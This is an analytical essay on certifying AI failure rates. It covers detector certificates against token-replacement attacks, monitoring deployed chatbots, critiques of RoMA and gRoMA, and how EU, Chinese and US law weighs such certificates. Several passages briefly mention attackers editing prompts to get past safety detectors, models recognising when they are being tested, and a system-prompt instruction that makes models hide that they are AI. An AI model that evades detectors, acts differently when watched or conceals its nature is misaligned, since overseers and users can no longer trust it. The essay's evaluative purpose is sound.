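1. Take a harmful request and make a million copies, hiding each token with a probability of 10%.
2. Have the detector label every copy, and calculate a lower bound, q, on the share it would flag. This is a Clopper–Pearson bound at 99% confidence.
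3. Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens in the request. Calculate the smallest share of copies that the detector could still flag, whichever tokens the attacker chose.
4. If that share is above a set threshold, no attack of this size can get the request past the detector.

With a hiding probability of b, the smallest share in the third step is

q − (1 − b^d)

A fraction b^d of the copies hide all d replaced tokens. These copies look exactly like copies of the original request, so the detector treats them the same way. For all other copies, the formula assumes the worst possible result from the detector.

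Suppose q is 99.5%. If the attacker replaces two tokens, the detector will still flag at least 0.5% of the copies (99.5% − 99%). If the attacker replaces three, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. Even if the detector flagged all million copies of the original request, the certificate would cover at most four replaced tokens.

With GPT-4o as the detector, the certificates covered an average of about two replaced tokens over 50 requests. That is close to the useful maximum for such short requests, because the researchers estimated that replacing about three tokens usually removes the harmful meaning. For longer requests, which they made by repeating the short ones, the certificates fell further short of this maximum.

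These certificates depend on a very sensitive threshold, under which the system treats a request as harmful if the detector flags more than 0.0046% of its copies. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the results with a 10% threshold, the average number of tokens covered fell to zero. They chose the low threshold by checking it on harmless prompts, but they don't claim to know how many harmless requests it would flag in general. Using it would also take a lot of computation, because an operator would need more than 20,000 copies of each incoming message to expect even one flag at that rate.

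The guarantee does not cover most of what real attackers do. It covers replaced tokens but not added or deleted ones, so it does not apply when an attacker rewrites the whole request. It covers the detector, not the chatbot's replies. The 99% confidence holds for each request separately. Over 50 requests, the chance of at least one wrong certificate could be about 39% if the errors were independent.

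The full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight specialized processors. Certifying 3,000 requests in this way would require three billion labeled copies for each detector, and the certificates would still cover only those requests and small edits of them. For now, an operator can more usefully state that its average bound covers ordinary use and publish a separate bound for a described set of attacks, noting that the second bound will hold only until attackers find new methods.

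### When the cases change after calibration

Kotte tested what happens when a system certified on one kind of data is used on another. In each of 16 experiments, Kotte set a language model's confidence cutoff using one dataset and then applied it to a different one, such as another set of general knowledge questions. The error rate on the cases the model answered was supposed to be at most 10%, but it was higher in 14 of the 16 experiments.

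An adaptive method that raised or lowered the cutoff after each case, depending on the errors so far, also missed the target in 14 of 16 experiments at all seven adjustment speeds that Kotte tried. The model's error rates on the new tasks would have been 40–84% if it had answered everything, so the method could meet the target only by declining a large share of cases.

The adaptive method worked much better when the data changed gradually. With data split by date or source, a fixed cutoff missed the target in 15 of 25 experiments and the adaptive one missed it in 1. Adaptation therefore seems to suit slow drift better than a move to a new population of users.

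Kotte also tried a monitor based on an anytime-valid test, which lets the model answer only while the evidence shows that its error rate is under control. The error rate never exceeded the target in the 16 experiments, because the monitor withheld answers whenever it couldn't certify the result. On easier tasks or with looser targets, it still allowed 65–97% of cases.

This monitor needs feedback on whether the model's answer would have been right, even when the model declines to give it. Kotte calls this full feedback and proves that it is necessary if there is no limit on how the data can change. A monitor that gets feedback only on answered cases has no evidence about new kinds of cases until it lets the model answer some of them, and those answers may be wrong.

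In the chatbot example, reviewers would have to label some of the draft replies that the safety filter blocked, as well as those that users received. They would also have to work quickly, because labels that arrive a month late describe last month's traffic. An automatic check can sometimes supply the labels for tasks such as writing code, but no such check exists for supportive replies to someone in crisis.

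### Changes that should end a certificate

A certificate should end when a change could raise the failure rate above what the test measured. Lamb and colleagues set the condition that the model, its settings, its system prompt and its prompts stay the same. This is a good starting point, although some changes are harmless.

| Change | Should the certificate end? |
|---|---|
| New model weights | Yes, even for a small update |
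| New system prompt | Yes |
| New tools, such as web search or memory | Yes, because they put new text in front of the model and let it do new things |
| New settings for choosing tokens | Yes |
| Different users | Yes, if the new mix includes people or topics that the test missed. If only the proportions changed, the operator can raise the bound instead |
| Stricter filter on single replies | No, if it only blocks more and the certificate limits the share of harmful replies sent |

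New weights can make one kind of reply worse even if the model improves overall. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 had some regressions in its responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, which the chatbot operator's certificate covers. Anthropic largely addressed these by updating the system prompt of its own chat service. A company that builds a companion chatbot on the same model with its own system prompt might not benefit from that update.

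System prompts can also do harm. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of whether models disclose that they are AI, a single instruction to hide it cut the disclosure rate below 30% even in the best-performing models. An operator could add such an instruction in a minute without changing the model.

Operators often change their systems. If the operator updated its chatbot every week and tested each version from scratch, reviewers would have to read about 156,000 conversations a year, and more if the operator divided its error probability among the 52 versions.

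The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment for a high-risk system only after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications.

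The legal rule therefore depends partly on what the provider planned, while the statistical rule depends on whether the failure rate could have changed. A provider could retrain its hiring tool as described in advance in its documents and need no new conformity assessment, even though the old bound on the failure rate no longer applied. If a recession brought a very different group of applicants, the provider would have modified nothing, but its old sample would no longer represent the people being assessed. A provider could reduce the gap between the two rules by including a new random sample in its plan for every update.

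### What monitoring adds

Monitoring means continuing to sample real conversations after release. This covers users' actual wording, any current attacks and unannounced changes. It also avoids most of the problem of models recognizing tests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking".

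Monitoring prevents more harm when reviewers check a larger share of conversations. Suppose reviewers read 100 of the operator's million conversations each day, and an update raises the violation rate to 1%. They have a 95% chance of finding a violation within three days, but by then the chatbot has produced about 30,000. If the update raises the rate only to 0.2%, reaching the same chance takes about 15 days, and the total is again about 30,000. The total doesn't depend on the violation rate, because reviewers see about one of every 10,000 violations either way.

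An automated judge can greatly reduce this number. Suppose the judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% reads 10,000 conversations a day and flags roughly 100 for reviewers to check. The reviewers do the same amount of work as before, but now have a 95% chance of finding a violation by the time about 330 violations have occurred. This assumes that the judge is as good at spotting the new violations as the old ones.

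At a violation rate of exactly 0.1%, 100 conversations a day would produce one violation every ten days on average, so finding one doesn't prove that the rate is higher. The operator needs a rule, fixed in advance, for when the evidence is strong enough to suspend the certificate. An anytime-valid test lets the operator apply that rule every day without raising the error probability.

The rule should also give little or no weight to old data. After a year without violations, the operator would have 36,500 clean conversations. If a bad update then raised the violation rate to 0.2%, twice the tolerated rate, reviewers would find about three violations in the first two weeks, but the average since the start would still be below 0.01%. The operator should therefore restart the count after each update or use only recent conversations.

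Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the AI research nonprofit Transluce, objected in Krywko's article that sampling random interactions doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. In the example, all 330 violations reached users before the reviewers were likely to notice them. That might be acceptable for clumsy remarks, but not for instructions for suicide. For the worst outputs, an operator needs to replay conversations and test attacks before each release, even though those tests are less representative than samples of real use.

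## What failure rate would be acceptable, and who decides

No matter how well the chatbot operator samples and monitors its conversations, its bound of about 0.1% can't settle whether the system complies until someone sets a tolerated failure rate. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set that rate, and their April 2026 proposal covers the whole process, from the authority's decision to the calculation that checks whether a system meets it. The case for a publicly chosen rate is much stronger than the case for their method of testing compliance.

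### A rate chosen in public

In the first stage, the authority fixes the tolerated failure rate and the range of inputs. For a car's camera, the range might be every ordinary image with up to a certain amount of glare or noise added. The authority publishes both choices with its reasons, so that people affected by the system can contest them. In the second stage, the developer calculates the bound on the failure rate, and repeats the test against the same two choices after a significant update.

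Levy and Perl compare the tolerated rate to a speed limit. Society accepts that some people will die in crashes at legal speeds because it also values getting around, and Levy and Perl consider it more honest to make such a choice openly. But a driver who kills someone while obeying the speed limit can still be liable, and the limit restricts how people drive rather than specifying how many deaths are acceptable. A tolerated failure rate comes much closer to specifying that, which may be one reason legislators avoid setting one.

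The authority would also need to choose the confidence level, which Levy and Perl leave open apart from an example at 99%. The operator's 3,000 clean conversations support an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence, but 0.054% at 80%. A developer that could pick its own confidence level could therefore nearly halve its bound without further testing.

### How RoMA estimates a failure rate

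The second stage relies on two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, introduced the first, which estimates how often small random changes to one input make a classifier confidently wrong. It works as follows:

1. Take one input, such as a photo of a truck, and make 1,000 copies with small random changes.
2. Run the classifier on each copy, and record the highest confidence score that it gives to any label other than the one it gave the original.
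3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), using the Anderson–Darling test. If they don't, replace each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, choosing λ to make the scores look as normal as possible, and check again. This is the Box–Cox transformation. If the scores still aren't normal, stop without a result.
4. Use the mean and standard deviation of the scores to calculate how often a score would exceed a cutoff, such as 60%. This is the estimated failure rate for that input.

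In one example, the scores averaged 49.9% with a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points. The 60% cutoff is about 1.7 standard deviations above that average, so if the scores are normally distributed, roughly 4% of random changes would make the classifier confidently wrong.

The fitted curve lets testers estimate a failure rate without seeing a failure. If all 1,000 scores are far below the cutoff, a simple count gives zero, but the curve still gives an estimate. Levy and Katz consider direct counting infeasible because such failures are usually so rare.

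They don't count a wrong label with a score below the cutoff as a failure, because they expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when its confidence is low. That makes sense for a pilot with time to react, but less so for a driver who is about to hit someone. (Readers of Levy and Perl should know that they use δ both for this cutoff and for the tolerated failure rate.)

Levy and Katz tested RoMA on 10,000 small images in ten categories. Fewer than 13% of the images produced normally distributed scores before the transformation. After it, RoMA still gave no estimate for 18% of queries in one experiment and 10% in another. The average failure rate ranged from 0.6% for trucks to 2.9% for cats. Testers could count failures this common without fitting a curve. If they made one altered copy of each of 1,000 cat photos, they could expect about 29 failures.

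### How gRoMA leaves out ordinary mistakes

gRoMA extends the estimate from one input to a whole category, such as all airplanes. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, drew 100 images from each category, discarded any that the network mislabeled, ran RoMA on the rest and averaged the results. They then used Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far this average could be from the true one.

Discarding the images that the network mislabels is a serious flaw in a safety test. The network was 93.7% accurate, so it got about 6% of the unaltered test images wrong. gRoMA excluded those mistakes and gave the ten categories scores between 99.5% and 99.9%. Levy and Perl do the same when they apply the method to a car's automatic emergency brakes, sampling only images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian. A network that misses one pedestrian in 20 in clear daylight could therefore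 pass, because the calculation excludes those pedestrians.

The error margin is also weaker than it looks. Levy and colleagues accepted a margin of 5 percentage points and calculated that the chance of a larger error was below 0.16% in every category. But Hoeffding's inequality requires a range that the values can't leave, which for these scores is 0 to 1. With that range and 100 images, it limits the chance that the true average is more than 5 points worse only to

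exp(−2 × 100 × 0.05²) ≈ 61%

A much lower figure depends on the assumption that the scores stay within five standard deviations of their mean, which is plausible but not guaranteed. Even if the margin is right, a score of 99.5% with a margin of 5 points could mean a failure rate as high as 5.5%.

Both methods need a classifier with a fixed list of labels. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) applied RoMA to two small language models that label sentences as positive or negative. When words were replaced with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one model and 75% with the other. With simulated typing errors, the scores weren't normally distributed even after the transformation, although the estimates were still close to the exact values (94.44% against 94.61% for the better model). A chatbot has no list of wrong labels to score. Testers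 could use a guardrail model's scores instead, but the result would leave out any failures the guardrail misses.

If the scores aren't normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs until they are, and marking the rest as uncertified. This undermines their first stage, in which the authority was supposed to choose the range according to what the system will encounter. If the narrowed range excludes typing errors, for example, users will still make them, and the certificate won't cover those inputs.

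### One failure in a billion

For the braking system, Levy and Perl adopt aviation's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour of operation and propose using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size. At 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 2.3 × 10^18 images, while the exact formula for a sample with no failures requires about 4.6 billion. At a million images a second, testing would take about 73,000 years with Hoeffding's inequality and about 77 minutes with the exact formula.

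Even the smaller sample would be very hard to collect, because testers would need billions of different scenes, and altered copies of one photo don't count as independent cases.

These sample sizes are for a rate per image, but the aviation limit is per hour, and Levy and Perl don't convert between the two. A network that processes ten images a second processes 36,000 an hour. If it failed on one image in a billion, it would fail about once every 28,000 hours, a rate 36,000 times the aviation limit. To meet that limit, it could fail on only about one image in 36 trillion. One misread image might not cause a crash, since the next arrives a tenth of a second later, but a network that misses a pedestrian once will often miss the same pedestrian again.

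RoMA can estimate very low failure rates without billions of images because it extrapolates from a fitted curve, but the data can't confirm that the curve holds that far out. On a normal curve, a one-in-a-billion score lies six standard deviations above the mean, while the highest of 1,000 scores is typically only a little more than three above it. Suppose one altered copy in 10,000 makes the network fail completely, and the scores of all the others follow a perfect bell curve. A sample of 1,000 copies has about a 90% chance of containing none of these failures. The scores would then look normal, and RoMA could report a failure rate of one in a billion when the true rate was 100,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so lead to the certification of an unsafe system.

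They also cite evidence that RoMA's estimates are within 1% of the truth. That evidence comes from the same work on language models, in which Levy and colleagues checked RoMA against an exact method on six small artificial networks with failure rates between 11% and 95%. An error of one percentage point is tolerable at those rates, but it is ten million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion. The two largest errors were also underestimates, which is the dangerous direction. In one case, RoMA estimated a failure rate of 9.6% when the true rate was 10.6%. The researchers also tried five aviation collision-avoidance networks, but the exact method hadn't finished on any of them after 24 hours, so RoMA's accuracy on them is unknown.

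In the braking example, Levy and Perl describe the steps a developer would follow, but they don't measure any system and report no images, scores or bound. They call the example a proof of concept and list certifying a real system as a priority for future work, although in their conclusion they still credit it with producing "a concrete, auditable certificate".

None of these problems affects the first stage. An authority could set a tolerated rate and have developers use the exact formula on a random sample that includes ordinary mistakes. This would work well for a rate of 0.1%, but a rate of one in a billion would be hard to certify with any form of sampling.

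### What engineers already knew about rare failures

Engineers reached this limit decades ago with ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

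The wait is much shorter for a system that receives few inputs in use, if testers can run those inputs quickly. The table is based on an assumed time of a tenth of a second per test.

| How often the system receives an input in use | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
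| Once a month | 16 days |

A braking camera belongs in the top row. An AI system that makes one high-stakes decision a month could in theory belong in the bottom row. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers also have to check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. A clinician could need several minutes to judge a chatbot's reply to someone in crisis.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

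Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics. If someone starts with no information about a system and then sees it run for h₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another h hours is

h₀ / (h₀ + h)

The system has an even chance of running another billion hours without a failure only if it has already run for a billion hours without one. A developer's track record adds little confidence, because ten successes in ten projects give the next project only an 11/12 chance of success (about 92%) by the same kind of reasoning.

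They also mention that the one-in-a-billion requirement excludes software faults, which weakens the comparison with aviation. Aviation regulators deal with those faults through DO-178, a standard that prescribes how companies develop and document software. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini paraphrase the standard's position as being that software must have a very low failure probability, but that some other, insufficient method of certification is acceptable because nobody can prove this in practice. Aviation thus combines a numerical failure limit for the aircraft's functions with process duties for its software, so it resembles current AI law more than Levy and Perl suggest.

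Littlewood and Strigini think regulators should still ask for failure rates, though some engineers conclude the opposite from this. They argue that a calculation is useful when it reveals how little anyone knows about a system. They don't think one numerical limit applies to every system. They also note that faster computers have made much larger simulated tests possible. The weak point then becomes the test oracle, which decides whether each result is correct and, for a chatbot, is the judge. If a safety requirement is stricter than anyone can show a system meets, they see three honest choices: keep the system out of use, use it with limited confidence, or relax the requirement and treat that as a political decision about acceptable risk.

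According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but also notes that extreme reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that reliability can be measured for some software but that measuring it for all software is unlikely to be practical, so standards are unlikely to require it. Developers who only follow a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce a risk they could have measured.

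### Where a number could come from

Aviation's limit is meant to make such failures unlikely across a whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. An authority could set a limit for AI the same way, by deciding how much total harm is tolerable and dividing that by how often people use the system.

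Suppose an authority accepted a 10% chance that the operator's chatbot would give anyone instructions for suicide in the course of a year. With a million conversations a day, the tolerated rate would be about one in 3.5 billion. To certify this at 95% confidence, reviewers would need about 10 billion conversations without such instructions, or 28 years of traffic. The rate that the operator can certify, 0.1%, would allow 1,000 such conversations a day. For the worst outputs, then, nobody can certify a rate that most people would accept, so an authority also has to rely on safeguards, attack testing and incident reports. For clumsy or unhelpful replies, people might accept a rate that can be tested.

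An authority could instead compare a system with what it replaces. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot might reduce the existing risk because human surgeons fail quite often. The same reasoning could apply to hiring software, but only if someone has measured how often human recruiters reject qualified applicants.

Safety law may need more than one number to define acceptable risk. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* divides risks into three bands. The law bans the worst risks and leaves the smallest mostly alone. It tolerates those in the middle only if the provider has reduced them until any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. A tolerated rate t marks only the top of the middle band, so a certificate showing that u is at most t would not show whether the provider had reduced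 the risk far enough. An acceptable rate is even harder to set for harms to rights, because the Act has no numerical thresholds for bias or intrusions on privacy.

### Rates that rules already name

China has set numerical limits for generative AI. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on November 1, 2025. It requires at least 90% of a sample of a model's outputs to contain none of 31 listed risks. It also bars providers from training on data from a source if more than 5% of that data contains illegal or "unhealthy" information. The 5% limit was already in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which directs providers to submit a safety assessment when they file a service with the authorities.

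According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the current standard also sets limits on refusals. Testers draw 300 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They also draw 300 legitimate questions, and it may refuse at most 5% of those. The second limit stops a provider from passing by refusing everything.

The 90% requirement applies to the share of clean outputs in the sample and does not bound the model's true failure rate. Suppose testers sample 1,000 outputs and 100 contain a listed risk. The model just passes, but at 95% confidence its true failure rate could be as high as 11.7%. A model with a true rate of 11% would pass about one time in six. To certify a true rate of at most 10% at that confidence, testers could find no more than 84 failures.

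A chatbot with a 10% failure rate and a million conversations a day may produce fewer than 100,000 bad conversations. The standard defines model-generated content as raw output, so a filter might catch many failures before users see them. Ordinary use would also produce fewer failures than testing if the test prompts were chosen to provoke risky answers.

Another drawback of a single rate for 31 risks is that very different outputs count equally. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated both documents, notes that the risks in the 2024 version include copyright infringement, leaks of personal information and answers about China's political system. A precise pass rate doesn't make it legitimate to forbid something. Still, an official can judge a provider against a figure the provider didn't choose, which Article 9 of the EU AI Act doesn't make possible.

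American employment law uses a numerical threshold more cautiously. In 1978, four federal agencies adopted guidelines with a four-fifths rule for hiring. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the hiring process disadvantages that group. For example, if software advances 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio is 76%, which is below the threshold.

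But this threshold is only a rule of thumb. An employer below it can still defend its process as necessary for the job. An employer above it isn't necessarily safe, because the guidelines also let agencies act on smaller differences if these are significant both statistically and in practice. If the software advanced 42% of women, the ratio would be 84%, but with 10,000 applicants of each sex the gap would be far too large to be chance. If it advanced five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio would be only 60%, but the difference could easily be chance. AI law could likewise set a failure rate that triggers an investigation or requires the developer to justify itself, but being above or below that rate wouldn't automatically settle whether a system complies.

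The four-fifths rule also compares groups without limiting errors. Software that wrongly rejected half of all qualified men and half of all qualified women could satisfy it.

An acceptable failure rate is hardest to set for content that the law bans outright, because the tolerated rate is zero. A regulator could still set a rate for the safeguards. Under the EU's new ban on certain sexual images, for example, it could treat safeguards as sufficient if at most one in 100,000 realistic attempts to misuse a generator succeeds. A provider could show this with about 300,000 attempts and no failures. If people made 10,000 such attempts a day, the limit would still allow about 36 forbidden images a year. Many people would see that as permission for 36 victims, even though the rate would only define adequate safeguards and the images would remain illegal.

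### Objections from the people who bear the failures

The best reply to that reaction is that someone chooses a rate anyway. When the chatbot operator sets the cutoff for its safety filter, it decides how many harmful replies to let through in exchange for blocking fewer good ones. It may never calculate the number, and outsiders can't dispute a choice they don't know about. Levy and Perl want to move this judgment from the developer's private design decisions into a record that regulators can audit and the public can challenge.

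However, a low average failure rate doesn't justify a wrong decision to the person it harms. Suppose a law lets an agency's fraud software wrongly accuse up to 1% of the families it screens. If it screens 100,000 families, it could accuse 1,000 innocent ones, and none of them could learn why from the certificate. *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) makes a related point with the example of an AI system that suspends a user's account on strong statistical evidence, though nobody has checked whether the user's device was compromised. Lavi proposes that a decision should take effect only if it meets every required condition, so that strong evidence on one point can't make up for a missing check on another.

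This is a good reason to keep individual safeguards, but failure rates are still needed, because a person or software has to decide whether each condition is met, and that decision can also be wrong. A tolerated rate can determine whether the agency may use the software, while each accused family keeps its right to an explanation, an appeal and compensation.

Failures can also fall mainly on a few people. Levy and Perl treat the tolerated rate as a budget that the authority divides among different conditions, weighting each by how common it is:

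w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … ≤ t

Here p₁ is the failure rate in the first condition and w₁ is its weight. They apply this weighting to glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise, where it seems reasonable to tolerate more failures in rare conditions. Tolerating more failures for rare groups of people is much harder to defend. Suppose 0.5% of pedestrians use wheelchairs and a braking system misses 10% of them. Those misses add only 0.05 percentage points to the weighted total, so the system could meet an overall limit of 0.1%. An overall limit allows higher failure rates for smaller groups. An authority can prevent this by setting a separate limit for each group.

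The comparison with speed limits has a similar problem, because most people endangered by traffic also benefit from being able to travel. An agency that saves money by screening for fraud doesn't share the risk with the families it screens, so it will tend to accept a higher failure rate than they would.

### Who should choose the rate

Levy and Perl insist that developers must not set the tolerated rate, but they don't specify how an authority should choose it. They call for public deliberation, after which international standards bodies such as IEEE and ISO would turn the agreed rates into technical standards. They also warn that aviation's rate rests on decades of expert debate, whereas many uses of AI have no accident record or consensus to draw on.

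Standards committees know how to define a test, but they are poorly suited to deciding how many people a system may harm. Some of the companies that have to pass China's test helped draft the standard, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei's cloud business and DeepSeek. Universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security contributed too. European and international committees also rely heavily on industry experts, who, unlike most families accused of fraud, have the time and knowledge to take part.

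Dividing the work would make more sense. A legislature, or a regulator that answers to one, could choose the tolerated rate, the error probability and the groups that need their own limits, after hearing from the people whom failures would harm. A standards body could then define how to draw the sample and label the outputs, and developers could do the testing. The regulator would also have to review the rate regularly, since a limit that is hard for this year's systems to meet may be easy for next year's.

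A regulator that publishes an acceptable failure rate should start with failures that are common enough to measure, so that public debate about the target can draw on real error rates. It could also publish targets for rare failures, such as giving instructions for suicide or help with a biological weapon, but it would have to admit that no test before release can show that a system meets them.

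## What legal weight a certificate carries

Suppose a regulator set a limit of 0.1% for the chatbot, and the operator met it with a sound test, a reliable judge and the right definition of self-harm content. The certificate would still have no particular legal effect unless a rule gave it one. A rule could bar anyone from disputing a passing result, create a presumption of compliance that an authority can overturn, or let a court weigh the result with all the other evidence. EU product law relies heavily on presumptions, while American courts usually treat compliance as evidence.

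### The presumption of conformity

Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act (*AI Act Documents*), a high-risk system is presumed to meet the Act's requirements if it conforms to a harmonized standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. If a standard covers accuracy but not cybersecurity, a provider that follows it still has to show that its system is secure.

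The presumption of conformity comes from following the standard, so a good test result alone doesn't create it. Suppose a harmonized standard required makers of hiring tools to show, at 95% confidence, that their tools wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants. A provider with a valid upper bound of 1.8% could then claim the presumption for that requirement. Without such a standard, the same bound would be one item in the provider's documentation, and an authority could decide how much weight to give it.

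Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products already on sale, can rebut the presumption by finding that the system doesn't conform to the standard or that the standard falls short of what the Act requires. A member state or the European Parliament can also object to a standard. If the Commission agrees and withdraws the reference, every provider that relied on the standard loses the presumption.

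A company may have to change even a fully compliant system to keep it on sale. Under Article 82, an authority that finds that a compliant high-risk system still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must order the company to deal with that risk.

### Declarations and certificates

Most providers of Annex III systems will assess compliance themselves, so no outside body will issue them a certificate. Instead, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and so takes responsibility for the system's compliance. An authority that doubts the declaration can ask for the supporting documents.

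A notified body's certificate covers the documentation and quality management that the body reviewed. Article 44, as adopted in 2024, lets a certificate last up to four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, and the body can renew it after another assessment. A certificate could therefore remain legally valid for years after an update made the statistical bound in its file outdated.

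The notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements, but only once the body has discovered the problem and the provider has failed to fix it by the body's deadline.

### The certifier that never looked at the implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with industrial silicone that didn't meet quality standards. It had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to assess its quality system. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. French authorities discovered the industrial silicone in 2010.

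Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it wasn't using approved silicone. The German courts rejected her claim at first. The appeal court reasoned that certification exists to get products onto the market lawfully, not to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough when nobody suspected anything.

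The EU court disagreed about the purpose of certification, holding that a notified body's work is meant to protect the people who use the device. But the medical device rules of the time imposed no general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. A notified body had to take all necessary steps only when it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left national law to decide when patients could claim compensation from a careless certifier.

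In France, the argument was then about whether TÜV Rheinland had such evidence. The amount of approved gel that PIP bought obviously did not match the number of implants it made. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that a French appeals court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 each.

In May 2023, France's highest civil court ruled on several appeals in the PIP breast implant case, and accounts of the ruling differ. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reports that it definitively confirmed the certifier's liability. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) emphasizes that the court quashed each earlier judgment in whole or in part and sent the case to another appeals court. Both may be accurate, because a court can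 uphold a finding of negligence and still send other questions back. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further rulings from 2024, under which the certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections or follow up on suspicious facts.

TÜV Rheinland argues that its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the finished implants, and that PIP systematically hid the evidence. French criminal courts found that PIP had defrauded the certifier. But if a certifier checks only procedures, its certificate is weak evidence about the product, especially when the manufacturer is lying.

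An auditor of the chatbot operator could be in a similar position. Suppose it reads the protocol, interviews staff and accepts the operator's report of 3,000 clean conversations without reading any of them. If the operator's records also showed that crisis referrals had dropped by 90% in a month while traffic stayed the same, the auditor would have good reason to read some conversations itself. The EU court's ruling concerned medical devices, so other courts would have to decide whether the same duty applies to AI auditors.

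EU law now requires unannounced audits for many medical devices at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act provides for periodic audits and allows the notified body to run extra tests, but doesn't mention unannounced visits.

### Why a compliant company can still be liable in Europe

A company can follow every safety rule and still owe compensation to someone its product injures. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't at fault, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The original text said "after December 9", which would have left products launched that day covered by neither the old directive nor the new one, and the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date.

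Member states have to write the directive into their own law. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that five days before the deadline, Austria's parliament still hadn't received a government bill to do so.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, or the safety that the law requires. Compliance with safety rules deals directly only with the second of these. The directive also treats compliance and noncompliance very differently:

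| Situation | Effect on an injured person's claim |
|---|---|
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The court presumes a defect, which the company can try to disprove |
| The product meets every safety rule | The court takes this into account, but doesn't presume that the product is safe |
| Complying with the law caused the defect | The company isn't liable if it proves this |
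| Nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available | The company isn't liable if it proves this, though member states can remove this defense |
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to disclose | The court presumes a defect, which the company can try to disprove |

The defense for defects caused by the law is narrow. If a regulator tolerated violations in 0.1% of conversations, it would permit those violations but not require them. The operator therefore couldn't argue that it had to produce a harmful reply to comply.

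The defense for undiscoverable defects wouldn't help much either. It depends on what anyone could have discovered with the best available knowledge, rather than on what the operator found in its 3,000 conversations. For a chatbot on the operator's own servers, the relevant period also continues after launch, because the operator can still update the product.

A low failure rate may not matter once someone has been hurt. According to the directive's preamble, a court should presume that a glass bottle is defective if it explodes in ordinary use, because the malfunction is obvious. It doesn't matter how many other bottles stayed intact. If the chatbot gave someone instructions for suicide, the family could argue that this was an equally obvious malfunction. The operator might reply that the chatbot is safer than the public expects, and its certificate would support that argument. Courts have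 yet to settle how the directive applies to a chatbot's reply.

The operator might also argue that a harmful reply is information rather than a product, since the preamble excludes the content of media files and e-books from the definition of a product. The family would answer that the defect is in the AI system, which the same preamble names as a product.

An operator probably couldn't avoid liability by publishing the failure rate, for example in a notice that up to one conversation in 1,000 might contain self-harm content. According to the preamble, a company can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, because warnings alone don't make a defective product safe.

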